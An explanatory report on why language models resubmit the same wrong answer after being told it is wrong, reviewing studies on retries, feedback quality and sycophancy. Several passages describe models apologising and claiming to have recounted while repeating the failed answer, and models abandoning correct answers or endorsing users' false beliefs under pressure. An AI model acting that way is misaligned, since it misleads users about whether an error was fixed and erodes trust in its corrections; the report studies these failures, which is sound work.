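# Why language models resubmit nearly the same answer after being told it is wrong

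## What counts as resubmitting the same answer

When a user or software reports that a language model's answer is wrong, the model's next reply often contains the same answer. Suppose a user asks how many days after 3 March the first of April falls, and the model answers 28. The correct answer is 29. The user says 28 is wrong because March has 31 days. The model might reply "28" again. It might instead say, "You're right, and I apologise for the mistake. Counting again, 1 April falls exactly four weeks after 3 March." Or it might reply "30".

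The apologetic reply is awkward to classify because it accepts the correction and reports a recount but gives 28 again, since four weeks are 28 days. The reply of 30 is also wrong, but it is a different answer.

Here, an attempt is one complete answer submitted for judgement, and a retry is any attempt after the first. Corrective feedback is a message after an attempt saying that it is wrong, with or without the reason. A resubmission is a retry that gives the same answer as an earlier failed attempt, whatever the wording, so if 28 days was wrong, "28" and "exactly four weeks" are both resubmissions. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer "effective" if the model has not given it in any earlier turn, so a first answer of 30 would be effective even if it were also wrong.

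### How a model comes to answer twice

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. From the text so far, called the context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the token after that. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

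*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) uses the logarithm of this product to compare how likely a model is to write a given answer before and after a record of its failure enters the context.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same context always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how varied the draws are by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If "28" has a probability of 0.6, "29" has 0.3 and "30" has 0.1, then "28" comes up in 60% of draws at a temperature of 1, about 78% at 0.5 and about 47% at 2. Gumaan ran small models with greedy decoding, whereas Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for their main comparisons of frontier models. A repeat under greedy decoding shows only that the old answer is still the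 most probable, perhaps by a small margin.

The model stores nothing between replies, so the software around it resends the earlier turns each time. In the coding tests of Yen and colleagues, the model receives a single message containing the task, the attempt number, and every earlier attempt followed by its feedback. Liu and colleagues string together the question, the first answer, the words "Try Again", the next answer, and so on. In both setups, the model has to produce a better answer from text that includes the wrong one.

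When a model calls tools, runs code or plays a game, a harness takes the user's place. This program records the model's actions, runs them and decides what goes into the next context. Gumaan built one around a simulated office with twelve tools. The model writes a call such as find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'), and the harness executes it, appends the call and the result to the transcript, and runs the model again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) applies the same loop to Connect Four, where the model names a column and may get back a referee's message that the column is already full. Because a harness is ordinary software, a developer can change what it writes into the transcript.

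The probabilities come from training. In one stage, called reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics, the rule can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For chat assistants, the reward often comes from people's ratings of replies. In the usual set-up, as Liu and colleagues describe it, each problem ends after a single answer, so the model doesn't practice answering again after a failure.

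### Kinds of feedback

Unary feedback, the least informative kind, consists only of the message "try again". Liu and colleagues trained models by giving them this message after each wrong answer. A right answer ended the exchange, so the models never received a positive verdict.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong, without saying why, can give it more information than "try again". Researchers usually call this binary feedback. Yen and colleagues phrased theirs for code as "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." Their runs also stop at the first success, so in these experiments "wrong" and "try again" differ in little but wording. They differ more in ordinary conversation, where "try again" can be a request for a second version of something that was fine.

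Test output and error messages give the model more information. In Yen and colleagues' coding tests, the detailed feedback reports one or two of the failures, with the call the test made, the expected result and the actual result for each. Because this reveals the correct results for those cases, the message ends with an instruction to fix the general logic and not hard-code them. Error messages from a running program can also include the faulty line, as Python's do, which puts another copy of part of the failed answer into the context.

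A written critique can give a model more information than other kinds of feedback, but even a long one may help no more than "wrong" if the critic doesn't know the grading criteria. The critics in *Seq@K* were language models that differed in whether they had the criteria and whether they gave direct instructions or only asked probing questions. On one set of domain-reasoning tasks, critiques written without the criteria led to about as many repairs as no feedback.

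### Exact, canonical and semantic repeats

An exact repeat matches an earlier attempt character for character. Yen and colleagues describe one on a task that asked for a function to check several bank accounts for a negative balance. The task mistakenly omitted the function's name, but the tests called any_account_below_zero, and the feedback after the first failure showed that call. Qwen3 Coder Flash had named its function below_zero, and its second and third attempts were identical to the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same feedback, renamed its function and passed on the second attempt.

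Sampling makes a long answer hard to repeat exactly. If each of 200 tokens has a 99% chance of matching the previous answer, the whole text matches only about 13% of the time. Counts of exact repeats therefore tend to miss retries that differ by a comment or a space.

A canonical repeat is one that matches after a program removes surface differences such as argument order. Gumaan parsed each tool call and sorted its named arguments before comparing, so create_event(title='Review', day='Monday') and create_event(day='Monday', title='Review') count as the same call. Gumaan did this because one of the remedies being tested blocked the exact text of failed calls, and a model could have bypassed the block by reordering the arguments.

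A semantic repeat changes the wording but keeps the meaning or the behaviour. In another of Yen and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro plays a strength coach for women, and a user who is on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The model correctly refuses on its first attempt, but is told in feedback to base the refusal explicitly on the user's gender. In each retry, it rewords the refusal but still justifies it by the netball team, and all five attempts fail on the same point.

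Whether a repeat counts as canonical or semantic depends on what the comparing program can normalise. In Gumaan's games study, the same Connect Four move appears as "4", as "drop a disc into column 4" and, when columns are counted from zero, as "3". A few lines of code can reduce all three to one move. No such rule exists for the netball refusals, so a person or another model has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

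Any count also depends on two other choices. The first is which part of a reply to treat as the answer. In its fourth attempt at the bank-account task, Qwen3 Coder Flash pointed out the mismatch between the names, attributed it to a copying error in the task, and submitted the old name anyway, so it repeated the fault with a new explanation. A harder case comes from GPT-5.2, which was playing an adviser on side jobs who must decline off-topic questions. It was told that it should have declined a question about AI and painting, but every retry still argued that question and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. The retries differ as whole texts but are the same on the one point that the feedback raised. When answers must meet many requirements, it seems better to compare them on that point.

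The other choice is how far back to compare. Yen and colleagues count an exact repeat when a retry matches the attempt just before it, while Gumaan counts a match with any action that has already failed in the same run. If a model alternates between two wrong answers, every attempt from the third onwards is a repeat by Gumaan's count, but none is by Yen and colleagues'.

### When keeping an answer is right

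Resubmitting the same answer is not necessarily a fault. Users are sometimes mistaken, and then the model should keep its answer.

| | Answer kept | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback right (the answer was wrong) | Resubmission | Revision, to the right answer or to another wrong one |
| Feedback mistaken (the answer was right) | Proper persistence | Capitulation |

This report is about the top left cell, where a model keeps a wrong answer. Most research on models under pressure from users concerns the bottom right one, where a model abandons a right answer, and it is easy to apply findings about one to the other without noticing. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test the two rows on different questions in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Where a model's first answer was right, they apply pressure without new information. In their illustration, a model correctly calls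 Brendan Canty a musician, the user asks whether it is sure, and the model switches to poet. Where the first answer was wrong, they supply a reference note and check whether the model moves to the right answer. The score on this second test does not show how often models resubmit a wrong answer, because a model fails whether it keeps that answer or switches to another wrong one.

The same habit can lead a model to keep both right and wrong answers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with four-option exam questions. The prompt contained a note naming an option, sometimes preceded by the model's own earlier reasoning and answer. When that earlier answer was right, including it protected the answer against wrong notes. When it was wrong, including it reduced the share of answers corrected by a note that only named the right option from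 80% to 23%. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models give in to users' false claims through a failure in a generally useful process, that of revising answers in light of new text. If they are right, making a model stubborn will cause it to give in less often but resubmit wrong answers more often. Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold its correct answers. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it yielded to pressure fell by 33 points, and the rate at which it used evidence to correct its wrong answers fell by about 50 points.

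The feedback also affects how clearly resubmission is a failure. It is clear after a failed test, but not after a user says only "that's wrong", because the model can't tell from those words alone which row of the table applies.

### Whether the words accept the correction

The table does not record whether the text around the answer accepts the correction. This needs a separate check because a model can apologize and agree that it was wrong without changing the substance of its answer.

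*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 32,340 replies from 14 models to simulated users who had challenged an earlier answer, and classifies apologies separately from changes to the original claim. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim. Some of the kept claims will have been right, as when a model apologises and then repeats that the capital of the UK is London, so 59% is not the rate at which models resubmit wrong answers. It does show that an apology is poor evidence of a changed answer. Apologies were also much easier to classify than changes to the claim. The labelling model agreed with a human annotator on 97% of apologies, but on only 71% of judgements about whether the claim had been kept, softened, dropped or replaced.

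A resubmission that concedes nothing is not sycophantic by the usual definition, although people often call all resubmissions sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), which criticizes how loosely researchers use the word, gives the usual definition as adapting output to please users even when the result is flawed. A model that resubmits its answer without conceding anything hasn't adapted its output to please the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. Resubmission doesn't fit this definition either, because the user's claim that the answer is wrong is true, and the new answer conflicts with it.

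*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test with three conditions: the user expresses a belief or pushes back, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independence or proper correction. Politeness alone does not count as a shift. By this test, the bare "28" is not sycophantic, and neither is "Thanks for your message. It is 28." The reply that says "You're right" and then offers four weeks plausibly is, because it endorses the correction and leaves the user believing the error is fixed.

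Much of the evidence on resubmission comes from tasks where the reply is meant to contain only the answer, with no thanks or apology around it. Yen and colleagues' coding prompt asks for Python code with no explanation outside it, and Gumaan's office agents are supposed to reply with a tool call. When an agent repeats a failed call, it is responding only to a program's error message.

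## How often models resubmit after feedback

The rate varies widely between models. When Yen and colleagues ran four models on the same coding tasks, one resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its retries, and two others never did. Researchers know much less about how often models reword the same wrong answer, because a person or another model has to read the retries to find out.

### The Seq@K protocol

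The coding counts come from a wider test of how models use feedback. A common benchmark score, Pass@K, is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of K independent attempts. The model gets the same prompt every time and never sees its other attempts. Yen and colleagues propose a second score, Seq@K, which is the share of tasks a model solves within K successive attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The two formulas are almost the same:

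Pass@K = average over tasks of E[max(V(Y₁), …, V(Y_K))], with each Yₜ drawn from π(· | x)

Seq@K = average over tasks of E[max(V(Y₁), …, V(Y_K))], with each Yₜ drawn from π(· | x, Hₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, Yₜ is attempt t, and π is the model's probability distribution over answers. V is 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails, so the maximum is 1 if any attempt passes. E averages over the randomness of sampling. The only new term is Hₜ₋₁, the history of earlier attempts and the feedback on each.

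Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task in a fresh attempt. Its Pass@5 is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Its Seq@5 would also be about 92% if it ignored the history, but only 40% if it copied its first attempt every time. A model that resubmits its answer can therefore do worse with feedback than it would in five independent attempts.

A Seq@K figure means little unless it is reported with the kind of feedback the model received. Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with five attempts, and varied the feedback from a bare verdict to detailed critiques. They also measured how much attempts two to five added to the score for 26 combinations of model and benchmark, none of them in coding. The gain from more independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08, 95% interval −0.47 to +0.31). The interval is wide, but the result gives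 no reason to think that a model that gains from independent attempts will also gain from feedback.

### Exact repeats in code

The coding tasks came from two benchmarks, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, in which a model writes a simple Python function and then a harder one that builds on it. The researchers started with 50 tasks from each. They excluded 15 of the 100 from their coding comparisons, including the bank-account task described earlier, because the tests called a function that the prompt never named. They ran each model three times on the remaining 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro.

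The 48% figure is for Qwen3 Coder Flash, a coding model from Alibaba. The share was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each figure is an average over the model's six runs.

For sampled text, 48% is a very high rate. For a 200-token program to come out identical 48% of the time, each token must have about a 99.6% chance of matching the token in the same position in the previous attempt.

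The percentage is a share of retries, though, and a model makes more retries on the tasks it cannot solve. For example, a model might fail 20 tasks at first, fix ten of them on its first retry, and submit the same wrong program on all four retries for the other ten. Then 40 of its 50 retries are repeats, a rate of 80%, even though it got stuck on only half of the tasks. So the 48% does not mean that Qwen3 Coder Flash ignored the feedback on 48% of the tasks it failed.

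The success rates give a better idea of how much the repeats hurt performance. Each pair of figures in the table lists MBPP Pro first and HumanEval Pro second.

| Model | Exact repeats among retries | Solved in five independent attempts | Solved in five with a bare verdict | Solved in five with failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 45% / 33% | 48% / 33% | 67% / 46% |
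| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 59% / 34% | 59% / 38% | 77% / 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% / 25% | 62% / 33% | 98% / 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64% / 36% | 81% / 62% | 99% / 98% |

Without feedback, the four models score within 11 points of each other on HumanEval Pro. The gap is 52 points when they receive the failed tests as feedback. Gemini 3 Flash scores lowest in independent attempts but solves 89% of the tasks with feedback. Someone choosing a model for an agent by its Pass@5 could therefore easily pick the wrong one. Yen and colleagues simulated this choice with ten trial tasks. The model picked by Pass@5 went on to solve 71% of new HumanEval Pro tasks with feedback, while the one picked by Seq@3 solved 97%.

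The two models that sometimes repeat themselves exactly also gain least from feedback. But exact repeats can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3.2 rarely resubmits the same program, yet it still fails 42% of the HumanEval Pro tasks after seeing which tests it failed. Most of its unsuccessful retries must therefore differ from the previous attempt. Some may contain new mistakes, and others may repeat the old mistake with a variable renamed. A character-by-character comparison can't distinguish between these cases.

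### Retries that change the wrong thing

Yen and colleagues read 31 complete runs on 14 tasks to look beyond exact repeats. In one run, GPT-5.2 acted as the adviser on side jobs, and its retries changed only what nobody had criticised. Gemini 3 Flash got the same kind of feedback on that task, added the missing refusal in its third attempt and passed on its fourth. So the feedback was clear enough for at least one model to act on.

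Reading every run this way would have taken too long, so the researchers used their examples to write instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, which labelled retries from four sets of recorded runs covering coding, instruction-following and domain knowledge. For each retry, the researchers gave it the task, the grading criteria, the feedback, the earlier attempts and a line-by-line comparison of the latest two, but not which model had written them or whether the retry had passed. Claude listed each change requested in the feedback, judged whether the request was valid, and recorded whether the retry satisfied it, with a quotation as evidence.

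Of 842 retries, 186 (22%) satisfied none of the feedback, 289 (34%) satisfied some of it, and 367 (44%) satisfied all of it. Retries in the first group almost never passed. That group is the study's closest approximation to a count of semantic repeats, but a retry can depart completely from the old answer and still miss what the feedback asked for. Some retries in the middle group will have fixed one fault and resubmitted another.

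These percentages are approximate. Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a human, labelled the 842 retries, and three of the models it judged were also Claude models, though it didn't know which ones. As a check, Claude Sonnet independently labelled 165 of the retries and chose the same category for 80% of them. Corrected for chance agreement, that is a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.53 on the domain-knowledge tasks, so the labels are least reliable where answers are long and tasks have many requirements.

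The researchers also dropped 131 of the 1,035 retries they had labelled, about one in eight, because the feedback contained no valid request. In some cases, a test contradicted the task. A model that changed nothing in response to such feedback might well have been right. The retries came from benchmarks, where feedback should be cleaner than in ordinary use.

Even satisfying all of the feedback was often not enough, because a retry can repair the fault in question and break something that used to work. In one run, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast package for ethical problems under 18 requirements. One of these, requirement 4, was to flag damaging generalisations about groups. The numbers of the requirements it failed went like this:

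- first attempt: 4, 8, 11 and 16
- second attempt: 8, 11 and 16
- third attempt: 4 and 16
- fourth attempt: 4
- fifth attempt: 11

The number of failures falls, but requirement 4 fails, passes, and then fails again for two attempts, and requirement 11 passes twice before it fails at the end. When an old fault returns after a gap, it looks like progress if each attempt is compared only with the one before it. The pass-or-fail record doesn't show whether the model wrote the same offending sentence each time.

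### What the feedback has to contain

Some of these failures may come more from missing information than from stubbornness. Yen and colleagues tested this on CLBench DKR, a set of domain-knowledge tasks in which a grader checks each answer against a rubric of requirements. Five models each did 30 tasks under four conditions. For each task, the researchers took the attempt that met the most requirements and calculated the share of the first attempt's failures it fixed.

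| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

The first row is the baseline. A model that answers the same question afresh will meet some requirements it missed before, only because its answers vary, and choosing the best attempt favours answers that did well by chance. Neither the verdict alone nor the critique written without the rubric improved on this baseline.

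If the models had been copying their old answers, they would have repaired almost nothing, and the figure in the second row would have dropped far below the baseline. It fell by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −11.5 to +5.8, which leaves room for some copying but not a great deal. On these long written answers, the five models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6 Max) seem to vary about as much after a bare verdict as they do with no history, but not in the right direction.

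The jump in the last row seems to come from giving the critic the rubric, although for two of the models the style of the critique changed too. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 received direct instructions from the critic with the rubric but only probing questions from the one without it. For the other three models, both critics asked questions, and the figure still rose from 44% to 75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 42% to 70% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 31% to 72% for Qwen3.6 Max.

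A bare verdict can help more in coding. Compared with five independent attempts, it raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved by 17 points on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro. Yen and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to work out why its code failed. A capable model can check its program line by line against the task description and find the bug, but it has no comparable way to discover a requirement in a rubric it has never seen. The bare verdict did little for weaker models even in coding, changing the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most about three points in either direction.

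The complaint that "the model was told and didn't change" is therefore rather ambiguous. If the model was told only that its answer was wrong, a failed retry may show that it couldn't come up with anything else to try. That explanation doesn't apply if the feedback named the missing function and the model left it out again.

### Ten attempts with good feedback

One way to rule out missing information as the reason a model repeats its answer is to make the feedback as good as possible. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model solve a problem and a second model, which had the correct answer, explain what went wrong. The solver then tried again with its whole history in view, for up to ten attempts. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice exams and multiplying five-digit numbers. The solvers were Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Llama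 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking.

The second model also saw a worked solution where one existed. It was told to identify the faulty steps without giving away the answer, and a program then masked any mention of the answer in its feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the program removed the correct letter. On multiplication problems, it also hid the partial products, since the solver could otherwise have just added them up.

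With critiques from the stronger model, Maverick reached 73.3% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, up from about 47% with a bare verdict. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, up from about 86%. For each model and task, Jiang and colleagues also estimated a target accuracy, the score the model would reach if it made full use of all the feedback. To avoid blaming the model for bad feedback, they drew on a classification of the remaining errors. Every solver still levelled off below its target on every task.

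The multiple-choice results are better evidence about resubmission than the paper's headline scores. A GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected letter would reach the right one by its fourth attempt, even with no knowledge of science. Yet when told only that its answer was wrong, Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong after ten attempts. Each of those questions has only three wrong letters, so at least seven of the nine retries must have repeated a letter already marked wrong (leaving aside replies with no readable answer). The resubmission rate on those questions was therefore at least 78%, and wording doesn't affect this figure because the answer is a letter.

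On MMLU Pro, where a question can have ten options, the same reasoning guarantees only one repeat in ten wrong attempts, because a model could choose nine different wrong options first.

In one published example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat and cited the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The critic replied at length that the revolution started with a different cereal, without naming it. Scout chose wheat and cited Borlaug again, adding that his varieties were considered a catalyst for the revolution. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback, and it clearly fits the pattern of resubmission. But wheat is a historically reasonable answer, and the critic had to defend the benchmark's answer key whether or not the key was right. Scout may therefore have been right to keep its answer.

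### What the remaining errors were

To find out why problems stayed unsolved, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the failures of the two Claude 3.7 versions into three groups. "Feedback resistance" meant that the model didn't use sound feedback. "Feedback quality" meant that the feedback was wrong, vague or irrelevant. In one such case, about a homeowner who had missed two insurance payments, the critic repeatedly gave a reading of the contract that led away from the correct option. The third group held all other failures, such as answers in the wrong format. Two people labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time.

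| Task | Feedback resistance, Claude 3.7 | Feedback resistance, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of the problems still unsolved after ten attempts, which are few when a good solver gets good feedback. The 85.7% for GPQA could be just six problems out of seven. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right on the first attempt and corrects 15 of the other 20 after feedback. If four of the remaining five count as resistance, its resistance rate is 80%, even though it corrected three quarters of its mistakes.

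The name can also mislead. It suggests a model that won't change its answer, but it covers any failure to use sound feedback, and some of those failures must come from inability. Scout solved only 2.2% of the five-digit multiplications on its first attempt. If it gets a clear explanation of its error and then makes a different mistake in the addition, that counts as a failure to use feedback even though the model did not resist the correction.

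Jiang and colleagues also tested several explanations, most of which their results did not support. Using Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar a subject was, they found no consistent link between familiarity and resistance to feedback. Harder problems did not produce more resistance either: Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, although it started lower. The three Llama models also had few failures in common. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of them failed, all three failed only 7%, and for five-digit multiplication the figure was below 1%. The overlap was largest on AIME, at 36%, but that figure comes from only 14 problems.

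Confidence gave a more complicated result. In an earlier draft, the researchers measured it as the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, and this did not predict how much a model would improve. In the published paper they use semantic entropy instead. To compute this, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the samples spread over the groups:

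H = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

If nine samples in ten give the same answer and one differs, semantic entropy (H) is about 0.33, using natural logarithms. If the samples divide evenly among five answers, it is about 1.61. Confidence does matter by this measure, because models resisted correction on questions where their answers had low entropy. The two results are compatible because token probabilities also fall when a model could phrase an answer in several ways, whereas semantic entropy ignores phrasing and measures only uncertainty about the answer itself.

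That makes a narrow range of answers the best-supported explanation in the paper, though the evidence is a correlation and doesn't show why the range is narrow. Two attempts to widen the range, progressively raising the temperature and rejecting answers already tried, helped the Llama 4 models but didn't bring them up to their targets.

Most of the runs used a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding), so the models probably resubmitted similar answers more often than they would in a chat product, where sampling is normal.

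### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced every solver in that study, and they may not level off in the same way. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions, Yen and colleagues gave seven models from 2025 and 2026 the grader's verdict on each requirement. The models solved between 40% and 67% of the 30 tasks on the first attempt and between 93% and 100% within five attempts. With five independent attempts they solved between 50% and 83%, so most of the gain did not come from having more tries. Yen and colleagues also cite RefineBench (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), where models improved little when they refined their answers without help but got nearly full marks with targeted feedback.

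These results make it hard to argue that language models in general cannot take correction. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier signs that models have trouble with instructions that refute them, including RefuteBench, a 2024 benchmark by Yan, Luo and Zhang. Current models respond to a clear list of unmet requirements much better than that earlier work would suggest.

Still, models passed only 27% to 50% of the domain-knowledge tasks in five attempts, even with feedback from critics who had access to the rubric. Some models stopped improving early. Gemini 3 Flash went from 3% to 23% on its first retry and gained only one more task in the next three, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0% to 17%, 27%, 47% and then 50%. The two models had different critics, so the feedback may explain part of the difference. A test with a single retry would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash above Claude Opus 4.7, which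 finished well ahead of it.

How the harness stores the history also affects the result. Yen and colleagues tried replacing earlier attempts with a summary on six benchmarks, and this lowered success on three of them.

### Comparing the figures

The 48%, the 22% and the 63% to 100% are shares of different things, so they can't be compared directly as rates of resubmission.

| Figure | Share of what | How the researchers decided |
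|---|---|---|
| 0% to 48% exact repeats | All retries in coding | Character-by-character match with the attempt just before |
| 22% satisfying no feedback | Retries whose feedback made a valid request | Labels by Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26% of failures unrepaired with a rubric-aware critic | Requirements that the first attempt failed | The benchmark's grader, on the best attempt |
| 63% to 100% feedback resistance | Problems still unsolved after ten attempts | Labels by o4-mini |

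Only the first row counts repeated answers. A model could score badly on the other three while never giving the same answer twice.

Comparisons within a row are much safer. The four coding models faced the same tasks under the same rules, so the gap between 48% and zero comes from the models, even if the exact numbers would change with other tasks. The four feedback conditions can also be compared, since they used the same tasks and the same five models. Between the two papers, almost everything differs, including the models, the temperature, the number of attempts, and how much the feedback reveals. In the coding tests the model may see the expected output for a failed case, while Jiang and colleagues took care to hide the answer.

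To compare rates across studies, researchers would need to count every retry after sound feedback and check whether it means the same as any earlier failed answer in the run. The multiple-choice calculation comes closest and needs no judge, but it gives only a minimum rate and covers only questions the model never solved. In both papers, the feedback came from tests, graders or other models. Feedback from a person who types "no, that's still wrong" is often less precise than any of these, and the results for bare verdicts suggest that a model that can't check its own work may get very little from such a message.

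## Accepting a correction in words without acting on it

People often call a model sycophantic when it thanks them for a correction and then submits the same answer. A more neutral name for this is agreement without change. The word "sycophantic" implies that the behaviour comes from a tendency to please, and there is a plausible argument for how training could produce it:

1. Training on human preferences rewards agreeable replies.
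2. An apology is cheap to produce and easy to rate.
3. A corrected answer is hard to produce and hard to check.
4. Training can therefore improve the wording of a retry while the answer stays the same.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly while studying something else.

### Whether preference data rewards agreement

The reward for a chat assistant often comes from a second model, called a preference model, which learns to predict which of two replies people will choose.

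*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tied sycophancy to training on people's choices between replies. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature shifted the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. When the researchers selected replies using the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

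Later work makes the effect look weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much replies agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, with exceptions such as a 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

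Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. It weakens the argument about apologies less, because "You're right" is an appropriate reply to a user who corrects a wrong answer. They point out that a model trained on a dataset that rewards agreement for good reasons can still learn a general link between agreement and reward.

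A model can also pick up the habit of agreeing without any rater rewarding it directly. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, a model with a public training pipeline. Its preference stage, which trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those 11 both replies did what the user asked.

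The tendency seems to have come from the models that wrote the replies. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and the much less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. So preference training can make a model more agreeable, but not necessarily because people liked agreeable replies.

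### How the wording could improve without the answer

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that shows how this could work. In an idealised version of preference training, the probability of each reply is multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. The share of replies with some feature then changes by:

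change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of replies that had the feature before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over replies with and without it, and Z is the average over all replies. A feature spreads if replies with it tend to get high reward, and it spreads most easily if it was already fairly common.

Suppose a model apologises in half of its retries after a correction. Whether or not it apologises, it gives the right answer a tenth of the time and otherwise repeats its old answer. An apology gets a reward of 1, but a right answer gets only 0.2 because raters often miss it. At a training strength of 1, apologies rise from 50% to 73% of retries and right answers from 10% to 12%. Retries that apologise and repeat the old answer rise from 45% to 64%. Even if a right answer got the same reward as an apology, right answers would reach only 23%, because the model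 rarely gave one before training.

These numbers are invented, and the researchers in that study did not measure the reward for an apology. They did use public reward models to score replies to users with false beliefs. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, replies that endorsed the false belief scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. Sampling more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement with the false belief more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

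### Why apologies are easier to reward than corrections

A model can apologise for a mistake without having found one. When Sharma and colleagues answered correct replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Alnasser and colleagues found apologies in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. Apologising was only weakly related to changing the answer, since models kept the original claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of those without one.

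Users may also respond well to apologies. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 analysis of undergraduates' chat logs, apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement. But ChatGPT tends to apologise to students who correct it, and those students may already have been more engaged. Some of the apologies also came with a real correction, so students may have been responding to that instead.

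Checking whether a retry fixes the problem is harder. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error into each of a set of good answers, for example by making a program import the wrong library. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the faulty answers, with and without feedback on how to fix them. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions in cases where only the one with feedback had removed the error. For revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the corrected one 54.6% of the time and otherwise preferred the one that still had the error or called a tie.

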